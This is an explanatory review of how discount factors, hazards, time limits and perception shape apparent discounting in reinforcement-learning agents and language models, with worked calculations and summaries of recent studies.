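Moghimi and colleagues compared the two designs in 50 Atari games, using the same hyperbolic discount function. The time-consistent agent scored higher in 39, with a median gain of 18%. It still did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that was also given the time. However, the consistent agent becomes more patient as an episode continues. If it starts with equal weights on discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 per step, the 0.99 factor has 99% of the weight after 50 steps. Its advantage could therefore come partly from a longer time horizon.

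In 2011, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter analyzed a more general case, in which the discount function can change with the agent's age. Such an agent keeps to its plan if its weights on future dates stay proportional to the weights it started with, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which plan is best.

Another line of work lets the discount factor depend on the agent's situation. Martha White's 2017 framework allows a different factor for each transition between states, and Silviu Pitis's 2019 theory of rational sequential choice allows it to depend on the state and action. The TD error becomes

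r + γ(s, a, s′)V(s′) − V(s)

A discount factor of zero can mark the end of an episode, and a lower factor can represent a dangerous place. Agents that use these factors do not abandon their plans, because the V(s′) they plan with is the value they will use when they reach s′. If the state includes the remaining wait, the factors can also reproduce hyperbolic discounting of a single reward. They cannot do this for two rewards due at different times, because each reward would need its own discount factor on the same step.

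### Where recent gains come from

Several 2026 papers report that agents perform better when they learn over multiple horizons. Their experiments point to better representations, faster early learning and a better fit to each task's timescale. None of the three papers discussed below repeats Pathworld's test, in which an unknown hazard rate changes from one episode to the next.

The best evidence that several discount rates improve an agent's representations comes from *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026). They trained four networks on the same experience, with discount factors from 0.75 to 0.99 per step. Each network passed its internal features to the next, more patient network, whose errors could not alter those features. Only the network with a factor of 0.99 chose actions, so the agent's objective stayed exponential.

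This agent beat a single-network agent in 40 of 57 Atari games. Its mean final score was 1.06, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Extra size does not explain the gain, because a single-horizon network with a similar number of parameters scored about 0.94. A similarly large network with four heads on shared features scored 1.03, so much of the gain remained when the horizons shared one network. When all four networks used a discount factor of 0.99, the average score during training was 0.065 lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.112), so the shorter horizons themselves helped.

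Che and colleagues attribute this to the short-horizon networks learning features from steadier targets. TD learning relies on estimates of later value that keep changing, but a change 32 steps ahead has about 21 times less effect with a discount factor of 0.9 than with 0.99. In simulated walking and running tasks, the agent did slightly worse than its single-horizon counterpart during the first half of training but better during the second.

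*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) reports faster learning instead. Its agent has five discount factors from 0.70 to 0.99 per step and gives more weight to the higher ones when one action looks clearly better than the others. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent averaged 204 steps per episode over the whole run, against 217 for the best agent with one discount factor. It needed fewer steps than ordinary Q-learning in the first 50 episodes (366 against 402) but the same number in the last 50 (136). The features were fixed in advance, so better representations cannot explain the faster learning.

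Having several discount factors was not enough alone. An agent that gave the same five factors equal weight also averaged 217 steps. In six of the eight tasks, at least one single-factor agent did better than the new method, although the researchers had picked each single factor with hindsight. In three further tests with neural networks, a version of Fedus and colleagues' hyperbolic agent beat a standard agent with a factor of 0.99 in one task and did worse in the other two.

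*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) shows why the best mixture of discount rates might vary. In a grid where the agent had to collect 40 scattered rewards, horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best. In a four-room maze with a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. Their agent learned how much weight to give each of ten discount factors in each state while it moved through three tasks in turn.

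The agent earned between 36 and 40 of a possible 40 points throughout, close to the score of the best single discount factor for each task. But the researchers reset its exploration and learning rates at every switch, so it did not have to detect the changes unaided. In the maze, five runs settled on discount factors that worked poorly on their own, yet the agent still learned to reach the large reward in every run. The weights an agent learns therefore may not predict how patiently it will behave.

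## What discounting should be expected in agents that learn?

An agent's discount factor, γ, may not describe how the agent chooses. This factor weights rewards in the training objective, but the agent's apparent discount function also depends on how episodes end, what else the agent could do with its time, and what it can perceive and remember. An agent trained with no discounting (γ = 1) can still choose as if later rewards were worth less.

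### Endings, time limits and opportunity cost

Many training episodes can end before a reward arrives. If an episode continues with probability 0.95 after each step and γ is 0.99, a reward t steps away counts for (0.95 × 0.99)^t, so the agent chooses as if γ were about 0.94. Fedus and colleagues show that every policy has the same value whether the episode carries a risk of ending or the agent instead uses the discount function that matches that risk. An agent's choices in one environment therefore cannot show how much of its discounting comes from the risk and how much from its discount function.

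Time limits can have a similar effect. Suppose every episode stops after 100 steps and γ is 1. An agent that knows how many steps remain should count rewards in full if they arrive before the limit and ignore later ones, which is neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting. To an agent that doesn't know, the limit looks like a 1% chance of ending on each step. If rewards come at all stages of an episode, TD learning gives this agent an apparent discount factor of about 0.99.

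*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a remedy, partial-episode bootstrapping, in which the agent uses its own estimate of the last state's value when time runs out, instead of treating that state as worthless. The paper also explains why agents without a clock often perform well anyway. The limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, or something they observe may change with time and serve as a clock.

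When choices repeat, waiting for a larger reward has an opportunity cost because it delays later choices. Suppose an agent with a γ of 0.99 per step can have 2 units after 1 step or 4 units after 10. If the choice is offered once, the larger reward is worth more (3.62 against 1.98). If the choice returns indefinitely, 2 steps after each reward, always taking the smaller reward is worth more (66.7 against 31.8). If the pause is 40 steps instead, always taking the larger reward is worth more (9.2 against 5.9). An observer who saw the agent choose only in the version with short pauses, and treated each choice as a single offer, would wrongly conclude that γ was below 0.93.

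### One environment, three discount curves

Discounting depends as much on what the agent can perceive as on the environment. In an illustrative calculation, half of all episodes end with probability 0.1 per step and half with probability 0.5, and the agent cannot observe which kind it is in. A sign shows how many steps remain until a reward of 1 unit. The starting distance is uniformly distributed over a very long range, so the sign does not reveal how long the episode has lasted. The objective uses γ = 1.

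The chance of surviving the first step is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.70. Dangerous episodes tend to end early, so an agent that is still going is probably in a safe one. Its average chance of surviving the next step rises to 0.76, then to 0.81, and approaches 0.9. A TD learner that tracks elapsed time learns these changing chances. At the start of an episode, it values a reward t steps away at (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2, which falls by a smaller percentage with each step as t grows.

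A TD learner that cannot track elapsed time has to use one average survival rate for every step. Safe and dangerous episodes are equally common and last 10 and 2 steps on average, so 2 of every 12 steps end an episode. The learner therefore learns a survival rate of 10/12 per step, or about 0.83, and discounts a reward t steps away exponentially, by a factor of 0.83^t.

The learning method can also change the curve. TD learning builds long-range values from single-step predictions, whereas Monte Carlo learning averages the rewards that followed each state after an episode ends. Ten of every 12 steps belong to safe episodes, so a Monte Carlo learner without a clock values the reward at (5/6) × 0.9^t + (1/6) × 0.5^t, a curve that flattens.

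| Learner | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD with a clock, at the start of an episode | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| TD without a clock | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Monte Carlo without a clock | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The learners also differ in whether they keep to a plan. At the start of an episode, all of them would take 2 units immediately over 3 units three steps later. When both rewards are five steps further away, their choices diverge:

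- The TD learner with a clock prefers the 3 units (0.65 against 0.62). If it survives the five steps, it still prefers them, because it has learned that the episode is probably safe.
- The TD learner without a clock prefers the 2 units at both distances.
- The Monte Carlo learner prefers the 3 units from five steps away (1.08 against 0.99), but switches to the 2 units once they are available (2 against 1.9).

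Only the Monte Carlo learner has a reason to precommit, as some pigeons did. If a light showed which episodes were dangerous, any of the three learners could learn a discount factor of 0.9 for safe episodes and 0.5 for dangerous ones. The discount curve for each kind of episode would then be exponential, but an experimenter who averaged values over both kinds would still see a discount rate that fell with delay.

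An agent's discount curve depends on both its environment and how it represents its state, and the learning method can alter the curve further. Neither the value of γ nor the presence of a hazard is enough to predict whether an agent's discounting will look exponential or hyperbolic.

### What agents can tell about time

It is usually not obvious whether an agent can track time, and removing its memory does not guarantee that it can't tell how long it has waited. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) gave neural-network agents a timing task from animal research. Recurrent agents, which carry information in memory from one step to the next, learned to count time in their internal units. Feedforward agents have no such memory, but they also solved the task, by moving so that their position indicated how much time had passed.

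*Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* trained recurrent agents to report which of two signals, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, was longer. Some units became active at particular moments and others ramped up or down, as neurons do in animals that time intervals. Agents like these could learn a changing hazard. But both experiments tested timing, not choices between smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards, so they do not show what discount curves such agents would have.

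An agent may also fail to distinguish between delays. Most modern agents estimate values with a neural network, which gives similar values to states it represents similarly. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a network treats all waits from 11 to 20 steps as the same state. If it is trained on them equally often and learns their average value, it will value a reward at 0.20 of its size at every delay in that range. The correct values fall from 0.31 at 11 steps to 0.12 at 20. The apparent discount function would be flat over those delays although the objective is exponential, and the agent would wait nine extra steps for a slightly larger reward.

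### Deep agents in a foraging task

The most direct comparison with animals comes from patch foraging. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 recurrent agents in a simulated 3D world with two patches. The reward inside a patch fell by about 1% with each step the agent spent there, and the patch's color showed how much was left. Entering one patch refilled the other. The researchers varied the distance to the patches during training, then tested the agents at four distances from 6 to 12 meters.

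Like animals, the agents stayed in a patch longer when the next one was farther away, by about 9.6 steps per meter. They stayed 122 steps on average, 15.8 steps past the leaving time given by the marginal value theorem, calculated from the average reward the agents themselves earned. Overstaying lowers this average and makes the calculated leaving time later, so the agents were probably further from the best possible policy than 15.8 steps suggests.

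Discounting gives any forager a reason to stay longer, and it accounts for most of the agents' overstaying. The researchers trained three agents at each of four discount factors (γ), and agents with higher factors overstayed less. In the fitted line, a 0.001 increase in γ corresponds to a stay about 2.8 steps shorter relative to the benchmark. When the researchers recalculated the best leaving time using each agent's own discount factor, the average difference shrank to 0.9 steps, with a standard error of 2.8.

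The discount factor predicted the agents' average behavior well, but not their behavior in every condition. Even after the correction, they stayed too long at 6 and 8 meters and left too early at 12 meters, and these errors partly cancel in the average. Their networks may not have fully distinguished the distances, so that each agent's policy fell between the best policies for near and far patches.

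The rats that Kane and colleagues tested also overstayed, but overstaying alone does not show that an animal discounts hyperbolically, because Wispinski and colleagues' agents overstayed with a single exponential discount factor. Varying whether delays come before or after the reward would provide better evidence, but Wispinski and colleagues did not do this.

### Tuned and learned discount factors

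The discount factor in an agent's learning rule may not even represent its designer's goal. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove for several TD methods that lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularizer, a term that keeps a model from fitting noise in limited data. The reason is visible in the TD error. Suppose the designer wants a discount factor of γ but trains with a lower one, g. Then

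r + gV(s′) − V(s) = [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] − (γ − g)V(s′)

The bracketed expression is the error the designer intended, and the last term lowers the estimate in proportion to the predicted future value. When the agent has little data, those predictions are unreliable, and giving them less weight can improve its performance even on the original, more patient objective. The size of the improvement depends on how much data the agent has and how it collected them. A low γ may therefore reflect a shortage of data rather than a preference for early reward.

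An agent can also learn its own discount factor, γ, during training, as Xu and colleagues showed with Atari-playing agents in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent updates its policy using its current γ, evaluates the result using a separate, fixed discount factor, and shifts γ in the direction that would have improved that result. The fixed factor was 0.99 in one set of runs.

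Such an agent has a learned discount factor, which shapes each update, and a fixed one, which defines success. The learned factor is adjusted to raise the score under the fixed one, so a drop in the learned factor would not show that the agent had come to care less about the future. As with any trained agent, its choices might not follow either factor exactly.

### Delayed choices in language models

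Large language models can answer questions about delayed rewards without having waited for one. They first learn to predict human text, which contains many descriptions of impatient people, and then usually receive further training with rewards. A discount curve in their answers could come from either stage.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports the closest match to the usual human curve. Researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential fitted them poorly. In larger models, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse. The researchers conclude that larger models put considerable weight on the future, but that depends on how steep the curve is, which its shape does not show. The trend also covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because the researchers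 left out the rest.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured how steeply models discount delayed rewards, using the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between money today and more money later. The models' discount rates (k) were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people, so a payment loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and after 77 days for people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a small model less patient and a model twice its size more patient, which suggests that the measured k depends on how the model arrives at its answer.

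Evidence on whether models choose consistently is mixed. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It raised the later sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times, and reversed the order of the options half the time. It then found the annual interest rate that best fit each model's choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, every model but one scored at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. In a test of six models, giving the user different names had almost no effect.

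*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found much less consistency. It varied the amounts and delays together, and most models, including several that reason before answering, did not become steadily more likely to wait as the extra payment grew or the delay shrank. The disagreement may come partly from the tasks, because it is easier to be consistent when only one number changes from question to question.

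Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take deadlines into account. They offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and said that only results within one to five years mattered. The larger sum would arrive too late, but a model with 4 billion parameters chose it about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. A smooth discount curve from a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model can take time into account when planning.

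### Imitation or reward?

A preference learned by imitating text should change easily when the prompt calls for a different kind of person. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tested this with a version of the marshmallow experiment. In 19,200 runs, copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose at each simulated minute whether to eat the marshmallow for 1 point or keep waiting, with 2 points for waiting until the end. About 12.5% ate at the first opportunity, and 76% waited until the end.

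In each minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for a model told it was a child as for one told it was an adult. The odds for a model told it was neutral about sweets were 3% of those for one told it craved them. When the prompts gave neither an age nor a craving, almost every run lasted to the end. The points did not train the model, and no real time passed between the simulated minutes. The early eating therefore looks like role-play based on what the model has read about children and sweets.

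A plain instruction can have a similar effect. When *EconEvals* told models which interest rate the user wanted, every model tested applied it correctly at least 90% of the time. Since a sentence in the prompt can replace the rate a model uses without instruction, that rate is not a fixed preference in the way a pigeon's k might be. It may be the model's guess about what a typical user would want.

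Models sometimes describe their answers as imitation. In a transcript in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose 17 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, but chose the 20 cents when the earlier amount was 16 cents. Asked why it had switched, it referred to how people tend to value rewards and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. This explanation is weak evidence about what produced the choice. The model also once described the three-week difference as one week, and a switch observed at a single pair of dates fits exponential discounting as well as hyperbolic discounting.

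Researchers can also shift a model's preference by changing its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a pattern of activity associated with long-term answers to the middle layers of the 4-billion-parameter model. This raised the relative odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times, and subtracting the pattern lowered them. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applied the same kind of change to choices between dollars now and dollars later, a task the researchers had not used to find the pattern. These experiments show that a model has an internal representation that affects its choices about time, but either imitation or reward training could have produced it.

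To show that reward had shaped the preference, researchers would need to compare copies of one model that differed only in how delay was handled in training. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Discounting and length in language-model training

Reward training usually does not discount rewards, which makes it less likely to cause impatience. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor, γ, to 1. A model typically produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gets a single reward at the end. With a γ of 1, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 100 tokens or 10,000.

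Setting γ to 1 removes discounting within an episode, but it does not make a model infinitely patient, because the objective gives no weight to anything that happens after the episode ends. A limit on answer length imposes another cutoff, since a model that reaches the limit before finishing usually gets no reward for correctness.

Some researchers lower γ deliberately to get shorter answers. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the successful attempts, the expected reward when γ is close to 1 is roughly

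p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, the term with L becomes negligible, so length matters only when accuracy is equal. With a lower γ, a model can gain by giving up some accuracy to finish sooner. Suppose it can reason for 1,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or for 3,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The shorter method has the higher expected discounted reward when γ is 0.9999 per token (0.72 against 0.67), but the longer one does when γ is 0.99999 (0.87 against 0.79).

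Ayoub and colleagues' experiments show the same tradeoff. On grade-school math problems, discounting shortened one model's answers by 22% and another's by 13%, with almost no change in accuracy. On a harder set, it shortened both models' answers by about 22% and changed accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. For each model, the researchers had chosen the γ that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training, which partly explains why accuracy changed so little. When they varied γ more widely in another model, lower values could reduce accuracy.

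A fixed penalty per token is another way to penalize time. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty as equivalent to discounting, but the two can differ when success is unlikely. Suppose a problem needs 2,000 tokens and the model has a 10% chance of solving it. A penalty of 0.0001 per token totals 0.2, more than the expected reward of 0.1, so the model does better by stopping at once. With a γ of 0.9999 instead, trying is still worth 0.08, because discounting subtracts nothing from a failed attempt. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this kind of early stopping as a reason to prefer discounting, although discounting also reduces the weight of distant rewards.

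Discounting can change how a model reasons as well as how long it takes. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave different rewards their own discount factors. A low factor worked best for the repetition penalty because it tied the penalty to the tokens responsible. But with a lower factor for the correctness reward, the model changed approach more often and quickly gave up on ideas that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. This behavior looks like impatience, and in this case it does come from the training objective.

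Such a cost of time could also depend on the situation. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests pairing different discount factors with different instructions, ranging from working as quickly as possible to taking as much time as needed. *Engagement Process* (2026) describes a training experiment that could distinguish a cost of time from a simple limit. One copy of a model gets a reward that depends on a stated time budget. Two other copies get rewards only for correct answers, one with a limit of 8,000 tokens and the other with a limit of 16,000.

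All of these methods penalize token use. They do not directly teach a model to prefer $100 today to $120 next year, since both answers take about the same number of tokens to write. A model could learn to reason briefly and still recommend patient investments, or reason at length and recommend impatient ones. Whether training one of these behaviors affects the other is an open question.

### How far the comparison with animals goes

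Work on artificial agents confirms that different processes can produce the same discount curve. Like animals, these agents are also sensitive to the structure of a task, including the time between choices and what the subject can observe. For both, a k or γ fitted in one task may predict behavior poorly in another.

Animals and artificial agents are less similar in why they discount. A pigeon may come to the laboratory with evolved expectations about losing food. An agent trained from scratch has no evolutionary history, so its expectations about risk have to come from its training and design. A language model's nearest equivalent is what it learned from human text, which could give it a humanlike discount curve without exposing it to the hazards or hunger that may have produced the curve in people.

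Hunger also changes how much an animal values its next pellet during a session, whereas an agent's tenth reward counts as much as its first unless the designer decides otherwise. This makes discounting easier to measure accurately in agents, because a nonlinear relationship between the amount of a reward and its value cannot be mistaken for steep discounting.

A TD learner also doesn't need anything like dopamine neurons with different discount factors or the gradient across the striatum. Similar behavior can come from different internal mechanisms. In one agent that Wispinski and colleagues examined, some units ramped up faster before early departures from a patch, as neurons in monkeys' cingulate cortex do. But increasing the distance between patches changed only how far the agent's activity had to rise, while in monkeys it also slowed the ramping.

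### Tests that would identify the process

An experimenter can copy an agent, switch off its learning during the test, erase its memory, and retrain it from the same starting point with one change, none of which is possible with a pigeon. The basic measurement would still be the slope test, with both rewards delayed. Any slope other than 1 would need an explanation beyond the γ in the objective.

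The next step would be to vary the possible causes of discounting one at a time. The table gives the predicted effect of each change on an agent whose discounting has only one cause.

| Change | Fixed γ | Learned hazard | Pursuit of a high reward rate | Noisy forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with one constant hazard instead of a mixture | No change | The curve becomes exponential | No change if the reward rate stays the same | No change |
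| Lengthen the time between trials from 10 to 40 steps | Little change if later trials already count for little | No change if the hazard applies only during waits | k falls from 0.1 to 0.025 per step, if the agent earns nothing between trials | No change |
| Make forecasts of delayed rewards exact | No change | No change | No change | Discounting disappears |
| Erase the agent's memory during a wait | No change | The agent treats the wait as new | No change if the agent can still see the remaining delay | No change |

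The memory test would be especially informative in the two-hazard environment. After five safe steps, a TD learner with a clock expects to survive the next step with probability 0.88. Erasing its memory should return that probability to 0.70 and could make it take a smaller reward it would otherwise refuse. Erasing memory should not affect a TD learner that never kept track of time.

Experimenters should also control how rewards change while an agent waits. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that an agent should keep waiting as long as a reward grows proportionally faster than the agent discounts it. Suppose a reward starts at zero and grows by one unit per step, and the agent discounts at 5% per step. After 20 steps, the reward's growth rate has fallen to 1/20, or 5%, so the agent should collect it then. An observer who ignored the falling growth rate might think the agent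 had become less patient, although its discount rate never changed. Tannira and Bettencourt therefore recommend manipulating hazards separately from the growth, volatility and spoilage of rewards.

The most useful experiment for language models would train several copies of one model to choose between delayed rewards in a game with an invented currency, using a different γ or hazard for each copy. Every copy would answer the same questions about dollars and dates before and after training. If training changed choices in the game but not the answers about money, those answers would probably come from imitated text. If both changed in the direction of the new γ or hazard, reward training would have altered a more general preference about time. Repeating the questions with different assigned characters would show how much of that preference persists across roles.
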